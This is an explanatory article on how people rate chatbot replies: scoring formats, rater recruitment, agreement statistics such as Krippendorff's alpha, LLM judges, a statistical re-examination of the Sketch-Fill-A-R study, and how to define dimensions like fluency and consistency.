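# Human rating scales for chatbot responses: calibrating raters, choosing between scores and preferences, and telling dimensions apart

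## How people are asked to score chatbot responses

In human evaluation of a chatbot, people read its replies, or talk with it, and record how good they find the replies. Researchers use these ratings to compare systems, find faults and check automatic scoring methods. Open-ended conversation needs human judgement because many different replies can suit the same remark, so counting the words a reply shares with a reference answer is a poor measure of its quality. Raters usually judge several qualities, known as dimensions. Two common ones are fluency (whether the reply reads as natural, grammatical language) and consistency (whether it fits what the chatbot said before).

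Researchers do not ask these questions in a standard way. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers on open-ended chatbots. Nine had raters score fluency, using four different scales (0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 and 1 to 10). A score of 2 was therefore the top mark in some studies and close to the bottom in others.

### Two replies, four formats

Suppose a chatbot has told a user that the city museum closes on Mondays, and the user later asks which day would be best for a visit. One candidate reply is "Monday would be ideal, as the galleries are quietest early in the week." Another is "Better you go Tuesday, Monday it is shut the museum." The first reply is fluent but contradicts what the chatbot said earlier, while the second is clumsy but consistent.

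A rater could judge these replies in four formats. A graded rating gives one response a score on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5; many papers call this a Likert rating. A yes/no label gives one of two answers to a question about one response. In a forced choice, the rater says which of two responses is better and may not declare a tie. A graded preference also compares two responses, but records how much better the preferred one is. The table shows what one rater might enter.

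| Format | Question | Monday reply | Tuesday reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded rating of fluency | How fluent is this reply, from 1 to 5? | 5 | 2 |
| Graded rating of consistency | How consistent is this reply with the conversation, from 1 to 5? | 1 | 5 |
| Yes/no label | Does this reply contradict an earlier statement? | Yes | No |
| Forced choice | Which reply is better? | | Chosen |
| Graded preference | Which reply is better: slightly, clearly or much? | | Clearly better |

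The graded ratings keep the two dimensions separate but don't show which reply a user would rather have. The forced choice does, but the rater has to weigh grammar against accuracy, and only the result is recorded. Another rater who cared more about polish, or who had forgotten the remark about Mondays, might choose the Monday reply. If raters were asked only which reply is more fluent, the Monday reply should win easily.

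Researchers use "binary" for two of these formats, which measure different things. In *MEDAL* (2025), a framework for testing language models as evaluators of chatbots, "binary classification" means that annotators marked whether a given problem was present in a chatbot's responses. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, likewise call a two-valued consistency score binary. But Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, use "binary preference votes" for choices between two models. If both replies in the museum example had contradicted the earlier statement, both would have earned a "yes" label, while a forced choice would still have produced a winner. A researcher can report that a chatbot contradicts itself in 10% of its replies without reference to any other system,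 but a win rate depends on the opponent, so a chatbot that wins 70% of its comparisons may win only 40% against a stronger one.

Whether raters can declare a tie also matters. Petrova and colleagues, who work at the participant-recruitment company Prolific, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chat with two models side by side and then compare them on five dimensions, with ties allowed. People declared a tie in 10% of comparisons on overall quality, but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. A forced choice would have turned every tie into a win for one model, and many of those wins would probably have been close to random.

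### One reply or a whole conversation

In the museum example, the rater judges a single reply in its context. This is turn-level judging, where a turn is one speaker's contribution. In conversation-level judging, the rater gives one verdict on the whole exchange. Some faults are visible only at that level, such as a chatbot asking about the user's holiday four times, even though each question is fine on its own.

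Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had people judge both single replies and whole conversations, using several of the formats. In one task, a crowdworker chatted with a chatbot and marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting. After six messages from each side, the worker scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. In another task, the worker chose between two possible replies at every turn, one from each of two chatbots, and the chosen reply became part of the conversation. A third task showed raters two complete conversations and asked, for instance, which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation.

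Conversation-level scores are not simple averages of turn-level scores. When Smith and colleagues related the labels on each turn to the final score, later turns tended to carry more weight, which may mean that raters remembered the end of the conversation best. The opening turns also told raters little, because they were mostly greetings. The chatbots in that study are long obsolete, but raters' memory doesn't depend on which chatbots they score.

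People can rate their own conversation with a chatbot or an excerpt from a conversation they took no part in. Finch and Choi call the first interactive evaluation and the second static evaluation. In the studies they surveyed, the excerpt usually came from a conversation between humans, and the chatbot wrote only the last reply. Static evaluation of this kind changes both the rater's position and how much of the chatbot's behaviour the rater sees. Even so, 16 of the 20 papers used static evaluation, and two used interactive evaluation.

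To see how far ratings from the two positions differ, Finch and Choi took 100 complete conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which members of the public talk to university chatbots and score them from 1 to 5. They chose 20 conversations at each score. One of them then rated the same conversations, giving 36 the lowest score and only three the highest. Agreement with the users was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because only one expert rated the conversations, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from being an outsider, being an expert, or that person's own judgment.

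Some researchers try to close the gap between users' and outsiders' scores by telling outsiders to take the user's view. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), participants scored their own dialogues, and three outsiders then scored a subset as if they had been the users. Outsiders may not do this well. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the outsiders' scores on separate dimensions collapsed into one general impression of quality, a sign of the halo effect. But outsiders have no stake in the conversation, which may help them judge questions of fact, such as whether the chatbot contradicted itself.

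### Who the raters are

Most published ratings come from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Hired annotators do similar work through a company that selects them and usually pays more. University students are another common source. Some ratings come from experts, typically dialogue researchers or chatbot developers, and others from ordinary users who choose to talk to a deployed chatbot, as in the Alexa Prize.

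The choice of raters often depends on who is available. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), a study of how to evaluate chatbots, began with students and Mechanical Turk workers at about $10 an hour and annotators from the company Surge at about $20. Too few students took part and too few Mechanical Turk workers passed the training, so only the Surge annotators went on to the full study. According to the *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022), trained experts usually agree with one another more than crowdworkers do and are better at detecting differences between systems, but they are harder to recruit.

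Experts can agree with one another yet judge chatbots differently from lay people. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) collected judgements of conversations with the same four chatbots from students who had held the conversations, students who had not, Surge annotators and chatbot developers. The developers agreed well among themselves on overall quality, but they saw larger differences between the chatbots than the other groups did. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to find out what lay people would think, though they base this advice on only three developers.

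### What makes a set of scores trustworthy

Inter-rater agreement is how closely different raters judge the same item. The percentage of items on which raters give the same answer is a misleading measure of agreement when one answer is much more common than the others. Two raters who each flagged 5% of replies as unsafe at random would still agree on about 90% of them, nearly always on "safe". The annotators in *MEDAL* agreed in over 89% of cases on average, which is hard to interpret without knowing how common each problem was.

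Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that actually occurred with the disagreement that would occur if the same answers had landed on the items by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into 0 and 1. If the items were chatbot replies, 1 could mean "contradicts an earlier statement". Meg and Owen agree on six replies and differ on four, so the observed disagreement is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40. Together they gave fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two answers drawn at random from those twenty would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.44, or 0.095 using unrounded figures, which means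 their agreement is barely better than chance.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than they would by chance. For ordered scales, alpha can treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Social scientists commonly want at least 0.8 before they rely on data, and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. Ratings of conversations often fall below 0.667. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), three crowdworkers judged each item in conversations with recommendation chatbots. Alpha was 0.61 for the relevance of a single reply and 0.23 for whether the whole conversation aroused interest.

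A low alpha also needs careful interpretation. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), each of the 421 user turns was judged natural or not by three annotators from a pool. By majority vote, 82.1% of the turns were natural, yet alpha was 0.069. This is partly because when nearly all the answers are the same, chance alone produces little disagreement, so a modest number of real disagreements is enough to bring alpha close to zero. But the share of turns that individual annotators judged natural also ranged from 11.9% to 100%. Severity correction, a statistical adjustment for strict and lenient raters, is meant to remove such differences.

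Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement, either with new raters or with the same rater on another day. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, reports that one participant, asked again weeks later about their own conversation, matched about 80% of their earlier binary answers and 60% of their earlier choices between pairs. This is one person and one conversation, but it shows that even a rater's own answers can change. Averaging scores from several raters improves reliability because their individual errors partly cancel, although the raters agree with one another no more than before. If a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.3, the standard formula for averages puts the mean of five such raters at about 0.68, provided that their errors are independent.

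Validity is whether the scores measure what the researcher says they measure. If every rater took "consistent" to mean "confident in tone", they might all give the Monday reply a 5. They would then agree perfectly, but their scores would not measure contradiction.

A rating method's sensitivity is its ability to detect a real difference between systems with a given amount of rating work. Smith and colleagues measured it as the hours of crowdworker time needed for a statistically significant result, and found that no method was best for every pair of chatbots. The amount of rating needed rises steeply as systems become more alike. If a chatbot wins 60% of independent forced choices, it takes roughly 100 of them to make chance an unlikely explanation; if it wins 55%, it takes roughly 400. Raters who often disagree about single conversations can still rank two chatbots in the same order when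 their judgments are averaged over enough conversations.

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). It does not measure agreement. If one rater gives three replies 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, r is 1, because the second rater is always two points higher. Krippendorff's alpha for the same scores, treated as equally spaced, is 0. Researchers also correlate scores on different dimensions, to see whether replies that score well on fluency also score well on consistency. For this they often use Spearman's version, which correlates ranks instead of raw scores.

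### Why people still do the scoring

Language models now do much of this work. A researcher can give a model the conversation and the question and collect thousands of scores cheaply. Checking whether those scores match human judgement still requires human scores, because agreement among models doesn't show that they agree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. For judgements of whether the language was acceptable, the models' scores correlated with one another about as strongly as the humans' did (0.356 and 0.357), but the correlation between models and humans was only 0.207, or 58% of the correlation among humans. That share was 66% for judgements of whether an answer contained invented information and 88% for whether it met the checkable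 requirements of the task.

Results for conversation are similar, at least for smaller models. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) recorded 200 calls about flight bookings, most of them with AI agents, and asked people which of two calls had gone better. A human rater matched the other raters' verdict on task success 84% of the time. Picking the shorter call was right 65% of the time, and none of the model judges did better. The judges were all fairly small open models, so stronger ones might well do better.

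*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges on software text rather than chat. The study scored each older model judge, and each human rater in turn, against the pooled ratings of a human panel, leaving a rater's own scores out of the pool. Overall, the older judges scored lower than the humans, and the stronger judges Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on them. More capable models have appeared since, and new human scores are needed to find out whether they judge conversations as people do.

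## One study that used examples, five-point scores and forced choices

In *Sketch-Fill-A-R*, Shum, Zheng and colleagues (2019) showed raters examples of good and bad replies, then collected both five-point scores and forced choices for the same chatbots. The chatbots are long obsolete, but the study is still a useful worked example because the paper reports scores, vote counts and correlations between dimensions, which readers can use to check its conclusions.

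### The chatbots and the task

Each chatbot had a persona, a short list of facts about an imaginary speaker, such as "I'm a bee farmer". The personas and conversations came from the Persona-Chat dataset, which Zhang, Dinan and colleagues built by asking pairs of crowdworkers to chat in character (*Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, 2018).

Shum and colleagues' system, Sketch-Fill, first wrote a reply with gaps, such as "I love to ... and ...", and then filled the gaps with words from the persona. There were four variants. Sketch-Fill was the basic one. Sketch-Fill-A added attention, which gives more weight to the relevant parts of the conversation and persona. Sketch-Fill-R added reranking, in which the system produced several candidate replies and a separate language model selected the most probable. Sketch-Fill-A-R had both.

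The baseline was KVMemNet, a chatbot from Zhang and colleagues' paper. The original version picks its replies from sentences that people wrote in the training conversations, so high fluency scores would be unsurprising. It is unclear whether Shum and colleagues used this version, because the prediction-error score they list for the baseline, 34.54, is the one Zhang and colleagues reported for a different model, which writes replies word by word.

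The raters came from English-speaking countries. Before they started, they saw good and bad examples for every dimension, a step the paper calls calibration. They then judged replies in 100 randomly chosen conversations, with five raters for each. Fluency had its usual meaning, and a consistent reply was one that did not contradict the previous conversation. Engagingness covered how well the reply fitted the conversation and how likely the conversation was to continue. Raters scored replies from 1 to 5 on each dimension. In a separate setting, they chose which of two replies better fitted the conversation.

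### Scores and votes side by side

The table gives each variant's result first and the baseline's second.

| Variant | Fluency | Consistency | Engagingness | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch-Fill | 2.98 / 4.49 | 2.51 / 3.60 | 2.57 / 3.81 | 120 / 380 |
| Sketch-Fill-A | 2.75 / 4.54 | 2.49 / 3.57 | 2.51 / 3.77 | 103 / 396 |
| Sketch-Fill-R | 4.45 / 4.41 | 3.34 / 3.18 | 3.89 / 3.51 | 275 / 225 |
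| Sketch-Fill-A-R | 4.43 / 4.43 | 3.54 / 3.31 | 3.69 / 3.56 | 266 / 232 |

The five-point scores and the forced choices favored the same system in all four comparisons. The variants without reranking lost heavily, and those with it won narrowly. Shum and colleagues think reranking helped because it selected better persona words, which made the replies more fluent.

The paper's prose doesn't match this table. It names the basic and attention versions as the ones that beat the baseline "by a clear margin", but they lost by 380 to 120 and 396 to 103. It also describes small gains on every dimension for all the variants, although these two scored more than a point below the baseline on each. The scores and votes are consistent, so the mistake is almost certainly in the prose. The abstract's headline figure, a 55% preference for Sketch-Fill-A-R, is the result for Sketch-Fill-R; Sketch-Fill-A-R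 won 53%. The version published at a workshop in 2020 still has these errors.

The baseline's scores also varied between tests. Its consistency was 3.60 and 3.57 against the two weak variants but 3.18 and 3.31 against the two stronger ones, and its fluency and engagingness shifted in the same direction. If all four tests used the same 100 conversations, as the description suggests, the baseline's replies should have been the same each time. Raters may have scored them higher when they were also reading garbled replies, but different raters in each test could also explain the shift. In the published version, Shum, Zheng and colleagues (2020) say that each example contained a single reply, so a rater may not have seen the two side by side but could still have compared replies during a session. Whatever the cause, the baseline's largest shift in consistency (0.42) exceeds Sketch-Fill-A-R's advantage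 over it (0.23), so only scores within a row can safely be compared.

Sketch-Fill-R, one of the reranked variants, beat the baseline on engagingness by 0.38. Even if each conversation counts as only one observation, this difference is about 3.3 standard errors, based on the reported spread of the scores, and is larger than chance would normally produce. The reranked variants' other gains are all below 1.6 standard errors.

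### Are 275 votes out of 500 enough?

If raters had no preference between Sketch-Fill-R and the baseline, and all 500 votes were independent, we would expect about 250 votes for each, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 11.2. Sketch-Fill-R won 275, which is 25 ÷ 11.2, or about 2.24 standard deviations above an even split. Statisticians call this number z, and by convention they count a result as significant if z is beyond 1.96 in either direction, which happens by chance 5% of the time. For Sketch-Fill-A-R, which won 266 of 498 votes, z is about 1.52, so its lead is not significant even if we generously assume that the votes were independent. For the two heavy defeats, z is beyond 11, so they would still be significant after any reasonable correction.

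But the votes were not independent, because five raters judged each pair of replies. Where one reply was plainly better, most of the five would have chosen it, so five votes on one conversation are weaker evidence about the chatbots in general than five votes on five different conversations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem for test questions that come in groups. If the scores within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation. Perfect correlation in Shum and colleagues' study would leave 100 observations and a z of 1.0 for Sketch-Fill-R.

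The truth probably lies between perfect correlation and independence. Survey researchers use a correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of votes per conversation and ρ (rho) is the correlation between votes on the same conversation. With five votes per conversation and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The 500 votes carry as much information as about 278 independent ones, and z falls from 2.24 to 2.24 ÷ √1.8 ≈ 1.67. Any correlation above about 0.075 brings z below 1.96.

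Shum and colleagues did not publish the individual votes, so the actual correlation is unknown. For choices between two options, chance-corrected agreement between raters is a reasonable substitute, and it varies widely in recent studies. When three raters in *AttuneBench* chose between replies in the same conversation, agreement between pairs of raters was −0.02, 0.21 and 0.23. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students made forced choices between short stories, and agreement on overall preference was 0.038. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found a mean of 0.68 among five annotators comparing answers, but they could declare ties, and the figure counts only cases where both annotators picked a side. Without the tie option, many close cases would have become near-random votes, so 0.68 is probably too high for a forced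 choice.

| Correlation within a conversation | Independent votes that 500 are worth | z, Sketch-Fill-R | z, Sketch-Fill-A-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 0.04 | 431 | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 278 | 1.67 | 1.14 |
| 0.68 | 134 | 1.16 | 0.79 |

Votes can also depend on who casts them. In the short-story study, readers preferred stories by GPT-5, set to a high level of reasoning, to GPT-4o's in 62.9% of 140 votes. If the votes were independent, z would be about 3. But the readers had very different tastes. Across all the comparisons, one chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time and another 37%. Once the analysis allowed for differences between readers and between story pairs, the 95% interval for GPT-5's share ran from 45.7% to 80.8%, which includes an even split. Shum and colleagues don't report how many raters took part or how many votes each cast, so their results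 can't be adjusted in the same way. The votes alone don't establish that the reranked variants were better than the baseline, though they may well have been.

### How the three scores moved together

In the ratings of Sketch-Fill-A-R's replies, fluency had a Pearson correlation of 0.40 with consistency and 0.46 with engagingness, while the correlation between consistency and engagingness was 0.67. Shum and colleagues report similar correlations for the baseline. They suggest that fluency is easy to define and recognise, while consistency and engagingness are ambiguous and may partly overlap.

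Their definitions make some overlap likely. Engagingness included how well a reply fitted the previous conversation, and a reply that contradicts the conversation fits it badly. In the forced choice, raters picked the reply that best fitted the conversation. That wording is nearly the same as in the definition of engagingness, so the votes may measure engagingness more than overall quality.

Shum and colleagues also conclude that a reply must be fluent to be consistent or engaging. A correlation of 0.40 or 0.46 can't show that, since it would also appear if raters who liked a reply gave it higher scores on everything. Shum and colleagues don't say whether they calculated the correlations from individual scores or from averages over five raters, which can give quite different values.

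*Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020) tested a method for keeping chatbots in character, with three raters for each of 250 test examples. The method raised consistency scores while engagingness scores stayed about level. This fits the idea that raters can tell the two apart, at least when the systems differ mainly in consistency.

### Thirty longer conversations

Shum and colleagues also had users talk to the baseline and Sketch-Fill-A-R in 30 conversations of 20 turns, then score their own conversations on the same three dimensions.

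| Dimension | Baseline | Sketch-Fill-A-R |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.27 | 2.83 |
| Consistency | 2.15 | 3.72 |
| Engagingness | 1.93 | 2.41 |

The baseline was more fluent but much less consistent. In one conversation it mentioned watching a film with "my little girl", and when the user asked how old the daughter was, it replied that it didn't have any. The gap in consistency was 1.57 points, compared with 0.23 for single replies. Longer conversations give a chatbot more of its own statements to contradict, and the user is there to notice. (The abstract puts Sketch-Fill-A-R's advantage in consistency at 20%, but 3.72 is 73% higher than 2.15.)

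It is unclear whether there were 30 conversations with each chatbot or 30 in total. The consistency gap is about five standard errors with 30 conversations per chatbot and about 3.5 with 15. The differences in fluency and engagingness are below two standard errors in both cases, so only the consistency result is reliable.

The chatbot with the lower fluency score was the more consistent one, which is also evidence against the idea that fluency has to come first. Sketch-Fill-A-R's lead on both consistency and engagingness is only weak evidence for Shum and colleagues' view that the two dimensions are correlated in long conversations too. With only two chatbots, one of them had a fair chance of leading on both even if the dimensions were unrelated.

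Both chatbots scored far lower on fluency here than for single replies, where each averaged 4.43. Shum and colleagues suggest that the long conversations took the chatbots into situations unlike their training data. The raters were also taking part in the conversations rather than reading someone else's, and Shum and colleagues don't mention showing them examples first. Zhang and colleagues also used live conversations and scales of 1 to 5 to test the same type of baseline. It averaged 3.97 for fluency, 3.44 for consistency and 3.50 for engagingness, the last more than a point and a half above the score in Shum and colleagues' study. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues told raters to disregard fluency when judging engagingness, but differences in the raters or the chatbot could matter just as much.

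### Agreement, reliability and the effect of the examples

Shum and colleagues report no measure of inter-rater agreement, although similar studies did. *Exploiting Persona Information for Diverse Generation of Conversational Responses* (2019), also about chatbots with personas, reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.51 for engagingness. Like Krippendorff's alpha, Fleiss's kappa corrects for chance. In *Learning to Memorize Entailment and Discourse Relations for Persona-Consistent Dialogues* (2023), four annotators scored 100 replies based on Persona-Chat and reached 0.58 for fluency and 0.67 for consistency. Shum and colleagues' raters may have agreed as much as these or much less. Shum and colleagues attribute the wide spread of scores to raters' personal preferences and possible ambiguities in the task description, but agreement figures for each dimension would have helped to show where the raters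 disagreed.

No rater judged the same replies twice, so reliability over time is also unknown. Such reliability can be modest, as when ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time.

Low agreement would not necessarily make the ranking of the chatbots wrong. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons between six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts disagreed half the time on a five-point preference scale, yet the crowdworkers' and experts' judgments produced the same ranking of the six models. Sketch-Fill and Sketch-Fill-A would probably still lose heavily with different raters, but a 53% or 55% preference might not hold.

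The study also cannot show whether the examples of good and bad replies helped, because all the raters in the single-reply tests saw them. The paper does not reproduce the examples or mention testing whether raters understood them. The section on training covers other experiments that compare raters with and without such preparation.

The two sets of individual results in the published appendix suggest that raters still understood consistency differently. In one conversation, the chatbot's character had said "i run marathons", and the baseline's next reply included "i go running a lot". That reply is consistent under the definition, but its consistency scores averaged 2.40 with a standard deviation of 1.50. The only five whole-number scores that fit those figures are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5.

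## Defining the dimensions so that raters can tell them apart

When one rater scores a reply 1 for consistency and another scores it 5, they may disagree about the reply, or they may understand consistency differently. A good definition prevents the second problem by specifying four things.

A good definition of a dimension states whether raters are judging one response, the whole conversation or the speaker. It gives a criterion that raters can observe, so that someone who gives a low score can point to the words that caused it. It makes clear that a higher score is better. It also separates the dimension from the others by telling raters what to ignore. For example, Zhang and colleagues told raters to disregard fluency while judging engagingness.

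The table shows one way of defining four common dimensions. A higher score is better on all of them.

| Dimension | Object | What raters look for | What raters ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | One response | Natural, grammatical language | Whether it fits the conversation |
| Consistency | One response | No conflict with the chatbot's earlier statements or its persona | Whether it is on topic |
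| Relevance | One response | A connection with the user's last message | Whether it is correct or interesting |
| Engagingness | The conversation | A wish to go on talking | Small slips in grammar |

### Four awkward replies

Definitions that look clear can still fail on unusual replies, so it helps to test them on such replies before collecting scores. The last column of the next table shows how engaging a conversation would be if every reply were of the kind in that row.

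| Reply | Fluency | Consistency | Relevance | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grammatical non sequitur | High | High | Low | Low |
| "I don't know" | High | Usually high | Depends on the definition | Low |
| A reply that contradicts only the persona | High | Depends on the definition | High | Possibly high |
| A dull but correct answer | High | High | High | Depends on the definition |

Suppose a user says that their grandfather died last month, and the chatbot replies with a non sequitur, asking whether they have any pets. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) mentions this kind of reply as a frequent fault of its basic chatbot. The reply is grammatical and contradicts nothing, so it should score high on both fluency and consistency. But if the form has no relevance item, raters who want to record the fault have to lower another score.

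"I don't know" is harder to rate. Finch and Choi define relevant responses as those on topic with the immediate dialogue history, so the reply passes. It would probably fail under the definition in Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, which requires a relevant response to address the question well, with information the user can apply. Raters may also be unsure about consistency. If the chatbot has already said that the museum closes on Mondays, they need to know whether "I don't know" counts as a contradiction or only as forgetfulness.

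A chatbot with the persona of a bee farmer might say that it teaches maths without having mentioned its job before. Shum and colleagues' raters would have had to rate this reply consistent, because they checked replies only against the previous conversation. Finch and Choi's definition also covers other information known about the system. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, go further and include common sense and any knowledge given to the chatbot in advance. The reply is inconsistent under either of these wider definitions, but raters can notice this only if they have seen the persona.

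If a user asks which day is best for visiting the museum, "Tuesday" is a dull but correct answer. It would score poorly if engagingness meant only enjoyment, but Finch and Choi also define engaging responses as fulfilling the user's conversational goals, which "Tuesday" does. In small talk, the problem with a dull reply is that it is generic. In Liang and Li's example, a user says "I love tennis!" and gets the answer "That's nice", which would fit almost any remark. A reply about Roger Federer would be more specific. Researchers who want to measure this can add a dimension for informativeness or specificity. Otherwise, raters are likely to record the fault under engagingness or not at all.

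*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) describes a more systematic check, in which researchers deliberately damaged texts in 18 ways and had people judge which criteria each kind of damage should affect. A team planning a chatbot study could do the same with a few dozen replies. If its members can't agree on which scores each kind of damage should lower, the raters probably won't agree either.

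### Overlap that comes from the wording

Some definitions make a reply lose marks twice for one fault. Shum and colleagues, for example, judged consistency but also counted a reply's fit with the conversation towards engagingness. Finch and Choi wanted dimensions with little or no overlap, but their definition of engagingness has a similar problem, because an off-topic reply rarely fulfils the user's goals. Their definition of grammaticality covers semantic errors as well as grammatical ones, so raters could mark down a well-formed sentence because it makes no sense.

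Other definitions put several qualities into one score. Finch and Choi cite a paper in which a response had to fit in grammar, topic and logic to count as appropriate. Raters could then give a grammatical reply on the wrong topic almost any score, depending on which part they think matters most. Such combinations are common. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) found 50 questions to raters that combined two or more criteria, and they warn that answers to such questions vary more because people weigh the parts differently.

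### One name for several questions, several names for one

Howcroft and colleagues examined 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 on computer-generated text, including chatbot replies. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, and gave those qualities 204 names. When the researchers grouped the evaluations by what they seemed to measure, they found 71 criteria. Papers used "fluency" for 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, among them grammaticality, readability and similarity to human writing.

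The figure of 71 is only rough, because the papers often left out the information needed to sort their criteria. They gave no definition for 279 of the 478 evaluations and no question wording for 311. When nine annotators sorted the criteria from ten papers in a trial, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.12, and the five who agreed best reached 0.25. Howcroft and colleagues improved their instructions once more after that. Even so, if specialists with the whole paper couldn't agree on what raters had judged, other readers are unlikely to do better.

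Finch and Choi also found papers using different names for the same quality. The 20 papers they reviewed used 21 names for dimensions, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. Relevance, appropriateness, coherence, context coherence, logic and sensibleness all meant roughly that a reply fits what came before. One paper used "consistency" for whether a reply was fluent and grammatical. Liang and Li surveyed 105 chatbot papers from 2016 to 2020 and report that nearly half of those that claimed to measure fluency actually measured grammaticality or naturalness.

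The two surveys propose different standard lists. Finch and Choi's has eight dimensions: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity and overall quality. Liang and Li's has five: readability, relevance, consistency, informativeness and naturalness. They leave out engagingness because nobody can judge it from a single response, which is a good reason when raters see only one. They also reject overall quality as too vague, although it was the most popular criterion in their survey. But they keep naturalness, which they admit requires an overall judgement.

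Until researchers agree on one list of dimensions, scores from two studies are comparable only if the studies use the same question, answer options and instructions, as well as the same name for the dimension.

### The questionnaire of See and colleagues, item by item

See and colleagues published their full questionnaire, so readers can check what each score means. More than 100 crowdworkers rated each of 28 versions of a chatbot. Crowdworkers chatted with one version, or with another person, for six turns and then answered the questions below, in this order.

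| Dimension | What the rater was asked | Options | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | How much they enjoyed talking to the partner | 4 | A lot |
| Interestingness | How interesting or boring the conversation was | 4 | Very interesting |
| Inquisitiveness | How much the partner tried to get to know them | 4 | A good amount (third option) |
| Listening | How much the partner seemed to pay attention | 4 | Always |
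| Avoiding repetition | How repetitive the partner was | 3 | Always said something new |
| Fluency | How naturally the partner spoke English | 4 | Very natural |
| Making sense | How often the partner said something senseless | 4 | Everything made perfect sense |
| Humanness | Whether the partner was a bot or a human | 4 | Definitely a human |
| Persona retrieval | Which of two personas the partner had | 2 | The correct one |

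The number of answer options varies between dimensions. See and colleagues gave repetition three options because they found this made the instructions clearer. An average of 2.9 is therefore close to the maximum for avoiding repetition, but more than a point below it for engagingness.

The inquisitiveness scale runs from the partner asking nothing about the rater to the partner asking too much, and See and colleagues treat 3 as the ideal score. An average near 3 can be misleading, though. Ten raters who all choose "a good amount" average 3, and so do five who choose "some" and five who choose "too much". One version of the chatbot asked a question in 99.5% of its messages and averaged 2.94, closer to the ideal than the human partners, who averaged 2.63. Only 11.9% of raters said it asked too much, but its engagingness score was 2.84, compared with 3.07 for a version that asked questions in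 about 66% of its messages. For a scale like this, the share of raters who chose each option is more useful than the average.

Raters did not fully separate listening from other qualities. After reading 100 examples themselves, See and colleagues chose a setting that made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user, but crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener than the version without that adjustment. They suspect that the adjusted chatbot's replies, which used rarer words, made a little less sense, and that this bothered crowdworkers more than it bothered the researchers. Crowdworkers were rating how attentive the chatbot seemed, and a strange reply can seem inattentive even when it is on topic.

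The persona question measures whether raters can identify a chatbot's persona, which is narrower than consistency. A chatbot can reveal its persona by mentioning a related topic, such as bees, even if its sentences make no sense. One version used so many rare words that its fluency score was only 2.67, the second lowest of all, yet raters picked the right persona 92% of the time, as often as they did for human partners.

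### Interesting speaker or interesting conversation?

Interestingness was the only item about the conversation itself rather than the partner or the rater's enjoyment. See and colleagues had expected versions that used rarer, more specific words to be more interesting, but the scores hardly changed. The version with the second-strongest preference for rarer words scored 3.06, compared with 2.96 for a version without the adjustment.

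They then showed other crowdworkers pairs of the same conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting, telling them to disregard the person on the other side. This time the more specific version won 84.1% of about 300 forced choices. Two milder versions won 75.5% and 56.2%.

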